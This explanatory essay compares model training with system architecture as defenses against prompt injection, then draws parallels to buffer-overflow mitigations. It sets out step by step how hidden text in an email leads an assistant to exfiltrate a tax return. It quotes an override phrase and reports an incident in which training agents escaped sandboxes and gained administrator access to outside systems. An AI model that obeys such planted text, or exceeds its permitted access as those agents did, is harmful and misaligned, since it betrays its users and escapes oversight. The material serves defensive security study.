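# Whether Model Robustness or System Architecture Should Carry Prompt Injection Defense

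## What prompt injection is and what the two sides claim

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, files or a web browser, that it can use to act for a user. Prompt injection is an attack on such systems. The attacker places text in material the model is going to read, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's aims instead of the user's. Most of the argument about defenses concerns the indirect kind, where the user is honest and the material is hostile: a web page, a shared document, an email. (In direct prompt injection the user is the attacker.)

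The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer forbids. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend not to take prompt injection seriously, because jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, for example when a chatbot recites a recipe for napalm. But attackers can use prompt injection to steal from users.

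Two camps disagree about how to defend against prompt injection. One expects developers to train models until hijacking is rare enough to tolerate. The other assumes that some attacks will always work on the model, so it relies on ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

### How a hostile email takes over an assistant

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The rest of an agent is ordinary software running a loop. The software combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and feeds it to the model. When the model's output is formatted as a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model answers the user.

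Tool results, which strangers may have written, reach the model along with the instructions, all "glued together into a sequence of tokens", in Willison's phrase. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually label the parts. Each piece is placed in a message with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and a library function formats the messages into a single string with markers between them. A well-written library prevents text inside an email from breaking out of its role. But an attacker can still write a fake marker or a fake reply from the assistant, and the model may respond as if it were real. The genuine markers are also tokens, and although the model has been trained to give them weight, nothing in its construction forces it to.

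Consider an email assistant that can read incoming mail, search the user's files and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the day's unread mail. One message, supposedly from a supplier, has an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background. According to this paragraph, the assistant must first find the user's latest tax return and send it to an outside address for verification. If the attack works, the following happens:

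1. The model outputs a request to read the inbox. The software fetches the unread messages and adds them to the sequence, white text included.
2. The model's next output is a file search for "tax return", where a summary should have been.
3. The software runs the search, since the request is well formed and the assistant has permission to search files. The tax return joins the sequence.
4. The model outputs a request to send a message, with the document attached and the attacker's address as the recipient. The software sends it.
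5. The model writes the summary, and the user sees a perfectly normal answer.

There is no bug here in the usual sense, because every piece of software did what its programmers wrote it to do.

Agent developers describe much the same danger. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's AI browser, describes an email that gets an agent to forward tax documents. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025) describes white text that gets an agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential". Attacks can also do more than steal data. In an OpenAI demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO. An assistant that can send mail could also send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and the messages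 would pass the standard checks for forged email because they come from the user's account.

The injected text also does not have to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack that outside researchers reported to the company. It reads like a dull follow-up about restructuring materials, with a list of action items, and mentions in passing that the assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time with one particular user request.

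### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent can leak data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this the "lethal trifecta". Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or developer may have written. The email assistant meets all three conditions. Its inbox is enough to expose it to untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can write to it.

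Removing any one of these ingredients prevents the theft, but blocking every way to send data out is harder than it looks. If the developer deletes the send tool but the assistant's answers can still include images, an attacker can get the model to write an image link that points to the attacker's server and has the stolen data encoded in the address. The user's browser then sends the data when it tries to load the image. Willison advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid the trifecta entirely.

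The trifecta tests only for data theft, so it misses other harms. The resignation letter required no private data, only a hostile email and the ability to send one. OpenAI describes attacks more broadly, using two terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

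### Kinds of defense

A *model-level defense* changes how the model behaves, mainly through training. One common approach ranks the sources of text by privilege (developer, then user, then tool results) and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. Another approach, adversarial training, trains the model on attacks generated against it. A *system-level defense* is built into the software around the model. It might scan incoming mail for injections, strip them out, or restrict which actions the agent can take.

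Defenses also differ in whether they guarantee that an attack will fail. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a 2025 account of its own practice, Microsoft calls a defense *probabilistic* if it reduces the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. A *deterministic* defense guarantees by design that a particular attack will not succeed, even if the system has probabilistic components such as a language model.

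It is safer to define probabilistic defenses broadly, as any that make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Microsoft traces their weakness to randomness, for instance in how a model picks its next token, but this is a little too narrow. Even if a developer switches the randomness off, an attacker who rewords the email may still get the model to take a forbidden action.

The other definition includes the word "particular" because a rule enforced by software blocks only certain actions. Suppose the software blocks any message to an address outside the user's contacts. That rule holds whatever the model outputs, provided the software works and the attacker can't add a contact. It keeps the tax return from going to a stranger, but it doesn't stop the resignation letter from going to the CEO, who is in the contacts.

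It is tempting to equate model-level with probabilistic and system-level with deterministic, but the two distinctions do not line up:

| Defense for the email assistant | Where it sits | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore instructions in mail | Model | Probabilistic |
| Marking mail as untrusted in the text the model receives | System | Probabilistic |
| A detector that scans each message for injections | System | Probabilistic |
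| Refusing to send to addresses outside the contacts | System | Deterministic, for that one outcome |

Detectors can be confusing to classify. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, runs outside the agent's model, but it is itself a classifier trained on known injection techniques and may miss new ones. Willison sharply criticizes vendors who advertise that such products catch 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". No model-level defense comes with a guarantee, and whether anyone can practically build a model that provably keeps instructions and data apart is an open research question.

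### How researchers keep score

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tester writes 50 test cases for the email assistant, each with its own user request and attacker's goal, and makes 100 attempts on each. If 50 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, the ASR counted by attempts is 1%. Counted by test cases, it could range from 2%, if all the successes fall in one case, to 100%, if every case has one.

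Counting by test case gives ASR@k, the share of test cases in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Papers do not always use that label. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the percentage of attacks that succeeded as the attack success rate (ASR). *GPT-Red*, by a team at OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), uses the same term for the percentage of test instances in which at least one attack succeeds.

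An ASR also depends on the attacker. A *static attack* is a fixed text written in advance, such as "Oh, never mind, I changed my mind" followed by a new task. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker (these days usually another language model) tries a message against the particular defense, looks at what the agent did, rewrites the message and tries again. Chen and colleagues report that one earlier trained model had a static ASR in single digits but an ASR above 95% under the strongest adaptive attacks.

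An assistant that never opens an email has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless, so researchers also report *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes with the defense in place.

### The case for training the model

The companies that build frontier models argue most often for relying on model robustness. A general-purpose agent meets hostile text across what OpenAI calls an "effectively unbounded surface area", from calendar invites to forum posts, and it can do nearly anything the user can do in a browser. OpenAI says this makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Nobody can write a rule in advance for every bad request, but a model that has learned whose instructions to follow could refuse one that no rule anticipates and still be free to do everything else.

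Supporters also think defenders can stay ahead of attackers. OpenAI trains an attacker model to find injections before outsiders do, then trains the agent on whatever worked. The company can draw on its models' private reasoning and a great deal of computing power, which outside attackers lack. Wallace and colleagues expect a "flywheel" in which each more robust model provides a better training signal for the next attacker, which then finds harder attacks to train on. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, and Anthropic aims for agents that handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk".

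By the summer of 2026, some people were making stronger claims for model robustness. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called the company's new model, Opus 5, "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Yet few people hold this position without qualification, and most of the developers don't. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic said that an attack success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk", and it runs detectors alongside its trained models. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved". Chen and colleagues, who are academics, set out to rebut the idea that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. They conclude that "a model alone can be very robust", but they also call for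 several layers of defense. They also note, against the other camp, that sandboxes that people thought were guaranteed to be secure have failed too.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

An operating system assumes that any program it runs might be malicious, so it checks what the program asks to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by a group of security researchers that includes Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha, applies the same approach to agents. A reference monitor checks each security-relevant request from the model against a policy, and permits or rejects it before it takes effect. The approach is appealing because nobody has to know how an attack works. If the policy bars sending tax documents to strangers, the monitor should block the request whether it resulted from a deceptive email, a mistake or a flaw in the model's own goals. The argument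 also holds if the model is replaced with a different one.

Willison reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that an attacker whose text is in the sequence has complete control over the output, including tool requests. On that assumption, the email assistant must lose the ability to do anything consequential as soon as it has opened the inbox. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also leans toward this view. Its technical director, David C, calls for deterministic safeguards that do not depend on a language model in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

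This camp still sees some value in making models robust. The position paper calls that work "insufficient" but allows that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on everything else. Willison (2026) conceded in June that the labs' training appears to make attacks much harder, but still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Using both, and arguing about which comes first

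Most of the people involved therefore want both kinds of defense and disagree mainly about which should be primary. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where they exist, uses probabilistic ones where they don't, and tries to design products so that a successful injection does no harm. OpenAI's March 2026 post compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and succeed, so the company caps the refunds. But OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because the trained model refuses. A separate check on outgoing data is meant to catch the rest. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also combines the two kinds of defense. It has an auto mode in which a model assesses actions, as well as permission rules and an optional sandbox.

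The two sides differ in practice when the system's rules and the model's training would allow different actions. Someone who relies mainly on rules will accept an email assistant that cannot write to new addresses, even if this annoys users, because they believe the rule makes the product safe. If they relied mainly on training, they would relax the rule as the model improved.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) take neither side. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, they doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. They argue that whether information should go somewhere depends on context, and that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the norms in response will also block legitimate transfers. For example, a hostile email might contain no command, only a notice that the user's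 accountant has a new address. If the user then asks the assistant to send the tax return to the accountant, a model that ignores every instruction in its mail may still send it to the attacker. A rule against new addresses would prevent this, but it would also block the transfer when the accountant really has moved.

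## Classical secure-design principles applied to AI agents

The case for putting the defense outside the model is much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing machines could not support this securely because their designers had never expected a hostile user. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what a secure system would need. The attacker in that study was a legitimate user who could write and run any program. Controlling who can log in does not stop such a user, so the protection has to be in whatever controls the running programs.

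An agent that has read a hostile email is much like an untrusted program already running inside the system. It holds real permissions, and nobody can predict what it will try to do.

### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed the original reference monitor. Its policy can be a simple table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations (such as read or write) in the cells.

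Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must run on every access. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows that it works in every case.

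The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was doing work for a user. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it.

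A language model is even worse by this standard, because it has billions of parameters and no precise specification to check them against. If the model decides which actions are allowed, the system has no reference monitor in Anderson's sense, however well the model behaves.

Anderson was also skeptical of "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system by trying to break into it. Fixing a flaw the team finds doesn't show that no others remain, and if the team fails to get in, the only conclusion is that "the security state of the system is unknown". This is awkward for people who rely on model robustness, because an attack success rate only records what one set of attackers managed. Still, Anderson was asking for proof. If strong attackers try hard and mostly fail, that is some evidence that the attack is difficult, even though it proves nothing about the next attacker.

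### Least privilege, safe defaults and work factor

Researchers who study agents still cite the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts one of them, *least privilege*, under which a component should have only the rights its job needs. For example, an assistant that is summarizing mail shouldn't be able to search for tax returns.

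Two of the other principles restate Anderson's requirements. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple, so that someone can find flaws by reading the code. Normal use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens a forbidden path, because normal users never try that path.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses everything that nobody has expressly permitted. If a developer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user will complain, probably the same day. If the developer instead lists what is forbidden and leaves something out, nobody may notice until an attacker does. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same criticism of filters that block phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, so the list is never complete.

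The 1975 list also has a weaker principle, borrowed from physical security, that supporters of model robustness could cite. This principle, *work factor*, is to compare the effort needed to beat a defense with the attacker's resources. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second will get through them all in under half a second. Classical security theory therefore allowed for defenses that only make an attack harder.

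Saltzer and Schroeder thought the work factor principle applied only imperfectly to computers, because attackers often get in by finding a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. The effort needed to attack a trained model is also hard to estimate. A defender can calculate the number of four-letter passwords, but can't count the possible wordings of a hostile email or say what share of them would work.

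### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

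According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to specify which one it was using. The user presumably had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user has to supply a capability for the debugging output. A user who has none for the billing file can't get the compiler to write there, and no one has to check file names.

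The email assistant is also a deputy, since it holds the user's authority and works on text from strangers. David C says that the confused deputy is the right way to think about prompt injection, but that ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, whereas language models are "inherently confusable". Hardy could repair the compiler because its code treated statistics and debugging output as separate jobs, and each could get its own token. A language model has no line of code where a programmer could separate the user's request from the stranger's text. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, where parameterized queries ensure that the database never treats a user's input as a command.

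David C wants safeguards that contain no language model. One rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger who sends you an email can't search your files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has read the email. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and the failures may expose them.

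Models that predict the next token could still learn to tell instructions from data very reliably, so the argument that they are inherently confusable shows only that nothing guarantees this. David C claims only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. That is enough to justify designing for failure, but it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will fail.

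### One tool call, step by step

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a paper from Google, gives an example of a concrete policy. A user called Alice asks her agent to get her unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The policy for this task forbids deleting mail and permits sending it only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at her company and the subject line contains "urgent".

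Suppose one of the unread messages contains an instruction in white text to send Alice's tax return to an outside address, and the model follows it.

1. The model outputs a request to send a message, with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. So far this is only text, and nothing has happened.
2. The agent's software hands the request to the monitor instead of running it. The model has no other route to the mail tool.
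3. The monitor finds the policy's entry for sending mail and tests the arguments one at a time. The sender is Alice, which is fine. The recipient is not at her company, so the test fails.
4. The monitor refuses the request, and the software returns the reason to the model, which can propose something else. (In Tsai and Bagdasarian's prototype, the agent gives up if its commands keep failing, up to ten times.) If every test had passed, the mail tool would have sent the message and the result would have gone back to the model.

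The monitor never interprets the hostile email, so the email's wording can't manipulate it. But like the contacts rule that let the resignation letter through, this policy has gaps. An attacker could use the white text to tell the agent to send a phishing link to one of Alice's colleagues, with "urgent" in the subject line.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested monitors of increasing strength and found that this kind of attack remained. Their strongest monitor stopped data theft and unauthorized changes to settings, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing false statements in a report the agent was allowed to write. They conclude that no amount of extra argument checking would help.

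### What has to be trusted

The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor in the TCB. It excludes the model and, in general, the tools and their outputs.

A tool belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB) if enforcement depends on it. If Alice's mail tool secretly copied every message to a second address, the monitor's check of the first address would be pointless. Aljumaily and colleagues count all their tool implementations as trusted. The position paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the TCB itself, so the monitor must cope with any request the model might send.

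With the model outside the TCB, the security question becomes, in Aljumaily and colleagues' words, "is the policy right, is the code right". Programmers know how to work on such questions, but they can still get the answers wrong. The researchers tested each monitor against 33 working variants of their attacks, using tricks such as slipping an extra address into a list of recipients. A monitor that checked only which tool the model had called would admit 27 of them. Simple checks on the arguments would admit 18, and more careful checks 6. The best monitor, which gave the agent capabilities tied to the task and restricted where confidential data could go, would admit 1. All four monitors were deterministic, so calling a defense deterministic tells readers little about how good it is.

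Gaps in the policy also increase harm, because a monitor can't enforce a missing rule. The researchers simulated an attacker with full control of the model and scored the resulting harm from 0 to 10. Average harm behind the best monitor was 0.69 with a complete policy and 3.21 when each rule had only a 60% chance of being present. The exact figures don't mean much, because the simulation covered just 13 kinds of task and the researchers devised the scale themselves.

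### Why the position paper won't rely on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on the model alone, partly because attackers have repeatedly beaten model-based defenses, first for image classifiers and now for language models. The paper conjectures from this record that persistent attackers will always get past a model's learned separation of instructions from data. This is an extrapolation, and a supporter of training can reasonably answer that models are improving.

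A classical system's trusted computing base (TCB) is predictable because it is either deterministic or, where it uses cryptography, probabilistic with a known bound on the chance of failure. A safety model that approves or rejects actions has neither property. Nobody can prove that it allows the right actions, because there is no formal statement of what it should allow.

The paper's most practical point is that if a developer makes a policy stricter and leaves the enforcement unchanged, everything the policy used to block stays blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since it may stop new attacks but allow an old one to succeed again.

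The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable model will break out of any system meant to confine it. The paper addresses this with an incident at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated and got around network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper argues that this was a failure to apply the principles. The package service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, so mediation was never complete.

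That is true, but after any breach someone can name a principle that the builders failed to meet, so no breach counts as evidence against the principles. If one of the leading AI companies left a hole like this, other companies' systems will have holes too. The case for architecture then depends on those holes being rarer than the model's own failures, or easier to find and fix. The paper accepts that proper containment is difficult to build, particularly when it depends on large general-purpose services.

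It also lists three research problems as obstacles. One is separating instructions from data inside the model. Even successful separation wouldn't prevent attacks like the false notice about the accountant's address. Strict separation would also stop agents from doing useful things, such as learning how to use a service from its documentation.

Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and how secret it is, then enforces rules on where it may go. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES already apply it to agents. But a model mixes everything it reads, so the software has to assume that the output depends on all of it. Once an assistant has read a stranger's email and a tax return, anything it writes must carry both labels, and before long everything it writes carries every label. Developers can allow exceptions, but somebody has to decide when an exception is safe.

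The remaining problem is where the policy comes from, and it is the biggest difficulty for the whole approach.

### Turning a request into a policy

An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as all possible programs at once, so an agent has no developer who can list its permissions in advance. That leaves the job to the user, who types a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

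Fixed policies don't work well in this setting. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested two on 20 filing and email tasks. One blocked every action that changed anything, and the agent completed no tasks. The other allowed everything except deletion. The agent then completed 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy failed to stop inappropriate actions, such as forwarding mail by following instructions in a planted email.

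Tsai and Bagdasarian's own system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that these are early results on a small set of invented tasks.

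Because a language model wrote Alice's policy, the TCB again includes a model. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept this but show that model only the user's request and context the developer trusts, such as file names and known email addresses. It never sees the body of an email, so an attacker can't use an email to broaden the policy. This is an improvement on letting the model that reads the email decide what to allow, though an attacker can still exploit a policy that is already too broad.

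Conseca still falls short of the guarantee that the word "deterministic" suggests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes its policy writer is safe. It adds that a hijacked agent could guess what the policy allows, then reach a harmful goal through steps that each look innocent.

Sharma and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, to measure how much unneeded privilege such systems leave open. In one task, the user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing a standing payment to 1,200. The attacker plants an instruction to redirect a different standing payment to themselves. Both changes use the same tool, so a policy that only lists permitted tools can't allow one and block the other.

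The researchers also asked each system about the correct rent payment and three wrong versions of it. One system, AC4A, has a model write a policy once per task. It allowed all four payments when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the policy and refused all four when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did, although the enforcement method was the same. Permission Assistant, which has a model judge each request directly, got all four right with either model. One payment is too little to rank the systems on, but it shows that reliable enforcement can't correct an unreliable policy. Across the whole benchmark, the amount of open privilege changed with the choice of model and when the researchers asked the same questions twice.

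*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for verifying a policy before it is used: the request and the policy should agree about what to allow in every situation the agent could reach. But ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic check of that agreement will be probabilistic. *ActGov* (2026) describes a more modest check, in which a language model proposes rules and the system deploys them only if a formal solver finds no way for them to violate certain fixed security conditions. This check could establish, for example, that no new rule permits payments to unknown accounts, provided someone had written that condition down, but it couldn't establish which payment the user meant.

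Policies may also have to change partway through a task. Suppose Alice tells the agent to carry out whatever her manager's email asks for. What the policy should permit depends on the email, but Conseca keeps the email from the policy writer. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) think such cases are common. Someone debugging a program, for instance, can't list in advance the files they will need to open. The researchers point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so systems that can't adapt look better on the benchmark than they would in practice.

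Xiang and colleagues conclude that models will have to make some of the security decisions. They criticize the Progent system for giving raw tool results to the model that updates its policy, because an attacker's text can then reach that model directly. They would show the deciding model only a short, structured description of the proposed change and ask it a narrow question about the change. The model would still have to be robust, but only at one narrow task with restricted inputs, which should be easier to train for than resisting attacks in any text on the internet.

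Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't resolve real ambiguity about what a user wants, so the system has to ask. For example, if a web page tells a coding agent to install a package that looks relevant, the agent may not be able to tell whether the package is safe or whether the user would accept the risk, as people often do when they install software on a stranger's advice.

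## The precedent of memory-safety defenses that raise cost without removing flaws

Since the late 1990s, compilers and operating systems have come to rely heavily on *exploit mitigations*, although Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the work factor principle suited computers. These defenses make a software flaw harder to exploit without removing it. They are the best historical evidence that an imperfect defense can be worth having, and people who write about prompt injection often cite them.

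### How a buffer overflow works

Most of these mitigations target the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input, say 64 bytes for a line of text. The C language doesn't check whether the input fits. If someone sends 100 bytes and the programmer forgot to add a check, the last 36 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer.

Input that overflows a buffer often overwrites something valuable. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address where the program should resume afterwards. This *return address* sits close to the function's buffers, in a region of memory called the stack. In the classic attack, the attacker sends a short piece of machine code, enough padding to reach the return address, and a new address that points back to the code. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the attacker's code and runs it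 with the program's permissions.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares the memory-safety precedent to prompt injection in detail. An ordinary computer keeps code and data in the same memory, and a language model turns instructions and data into vectors in the same space. In both cases, untrusted input can act as instructions.

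The Morris worm made buffer overflows notorious in 1988. Ten years later they were still among the most common security problems, because people patched them one program at a time, after each overflow was found. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) sought a defense that would also work on overflows nobody had found yet.

### Stack canaries

StackGuard is a modified compiler that makes each function place an extra value, called a *canary*, next to the return address. An overflow writes bytes in order, so it normally overwrites the canary before it reaches the return address. The function checks the canary before it returns, and the program halts if the value has changed. The program picks the canary values at random when it starts, so an attacker can't know in advance which value to include in the input.

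Cowan and colleagues tried working attacks on eight vulnerable programs. Without StackGuard, every attack gave the attacker a command shell, but with it all eight failed, including two that exploited flaws announced after StackGuard was finished. Two of the attacks, on Perl and a program called SuperProbe, didn't change the return address. They failed only because StackGuard's canaries had shifted other things in memory, and adjusted versions of both succeeded.

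Newsham (1997) had already raised this objection on the Bugtraq security mailing list after reading an early version of the paper online. Newsham argued that StackGuard protected only the return address, so many programs would remain vulnerable. Cowan (1997) conceded the point the same day but said that StackGuard stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain.

Stopping most attacks was useful even though the flaws remained. An attacker who would have taken over the machine could now only crash a program, so developers could fix the flaw in the next release instead of rushing out a patch. The slowdown was modest, with the compiler itself, a large program, taking 7% longer to do a job with canaries. A stronger variant that blocked changes to return addresses also stopped the adjusted SuperProbe attack, but even in its faster form it made a program take three times as long as it did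 unprotected.

Canaries also depend on hardware details. *PIMROP* (2026) describes an attack on commercial chips that process data inside the memory itself. On these chips the stack grows in the opposite direction from usual, and the compiler put the canary on the wrong side of the buffer. The attack leaked the secret in 10 of 10 runs without disturbing the canary. After the researchers removed the flaw by making the program check the length of incoming data, the attack failed in all 10 runs.

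### Non-executable memory

Another mitigation prevents the processor from running code in memory that a program can write to. The attacker can still put machine code in the buffer, but the processor won't execute it. This defense is deterministic, but it only stops injected code from running.

Attackers responded by using code already loaded in memory. Almost every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, whose `system()` function runs any command it receives. In a *return-to-libc* attack, the attacker replaces the return address with the address of `system()` and passes it a command of their choice. The programmer known as Solar Designer, who also wrote an early Linux patch that made the stack non-executable, published this idea in 1997.

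Attackers later generalized the trick into *return-oriented programming*, which chains together short fragments of existing code. *The never ending war in the stack* (2020) describes a large spying campaign that used it against aerospace and defense companies. Non-executable memory still worked as designed, but it blocked only one route to the attacker's goal. The email assistant's contacts rule has the same limitation.

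### Address randomization and the guessing arithmetic

To reuse existing code, an attacker has to know where it is in memory. *Address space layout randomization* (ASLR) hides this by placing the program's memory regions at random positions when the program starts.

With *n* random bits, there are 2ⁿ equally likely positions, so one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try each position once and will need (2ⁿ + 1)/2 guesses on average, or roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹. If the program chooses a new layout after every guess, the attacker can't rule out positions already tried, and the average rises to 2ⁿ. Re-randomizing therefore only roughly doubles the work, as one extra random bit would.

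Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked an Apache web server running on 32-bit Linux. Its version of ASLR, called PaX, moved the libraries by one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 amounts, so the attack would need 32,768 guesses on average. The server also had non-executable memory. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker overflows a buffer and replaces the return address with a guess at the location of `usleep()`, a libc function that makes a program pause.
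2. If the guess is wrong, the process handling the connection crashes and the connection closes immediately. Apache starts a new process with the same layout, and the attacker tries the next position.
3. If the guess is right, the connection hangs for about 16 seconds.
4. The attacker now knows how far libc has moved, so can calculate the address of `system()`. One more overflow runs a command on the server.

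Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. The conditions favored the attacker, since the machines shared a fast local network and the researchers had added the overflow to Apache themselves, modeling it on a real one in an Oracle module. Still, Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, this kind of randomization did little more than slow worms slightly.

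They expected 64-bit machines to be different, because these would have at least 40 bits available for randomization. Scaling up the average time of the Apache attack shows how much this matters:

| Random bits | Average guesses, fixed layout | Average time at the speed of the Apache attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 216 seconds |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

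Every row shows the same defense. At 16 bits it fails in minutes, and at 40 bits nobody will beat it by guessing, so calling a defense "probabilistic" doesn't indicate how strong it is.

Wrong guesses also crash processes, which a defender can notice. Shacham and colleagues thought this would help little on 32-bit machines, because no administrator could diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a monitor that shut the server down automatically would give attackers an easy way to take a website offline. If the monitor instead allowed up to nine crashes a minute, an attacker making nine guesses a minute would need about two and a half days on average to guess 16 bits of randomness, but more than 100,000 years to guess 40 bits. A crash monitor that is weak on its own therefore becomes very effective when combined with enough randomness.

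### How leaks void the calculation

The figure of 2⁻ⁿ holds only if the attacker knows nothing about the layout. PaX moved each region as a block, so the distances between functions in a library stayed the same, and anyone with a copy of the library could look them up. If a separate flaw reveals where one function is, the attacker can use those distances to locate the rest. The chance of a correct guess then goes from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 1, and randomizing more bits doesn't lower it.

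Such leaks are a standard part of modern attacks. *The never ending war in the stack* describes one that exploited a processor weakness to get around the randomization of an operating system's kernel in 60 milliseconds.

A calculation of how hard a defense is to break can also be correct for one attack but too high for another. A traditional return-to-libc attack on PaX had to guess the positions of both the stack and the library, which came to 40 bits even on a 32-bit machine. Shacham and colleagues used a pointer that the program had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the library's 16 bits.

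*The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) makes these conditions explicit. It defines a defense as attack-resistant if, for every program in a stated class, a stated attacker succeeds with probability at most ε(*n*). The function ε must be *negligible*, which means that as *n* grows it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *n*, as 2⁻ⁿ does. Against one form of return-oriented programming, ordinary ASLR meets this definition only if the attacker can't make the program restart too many times.

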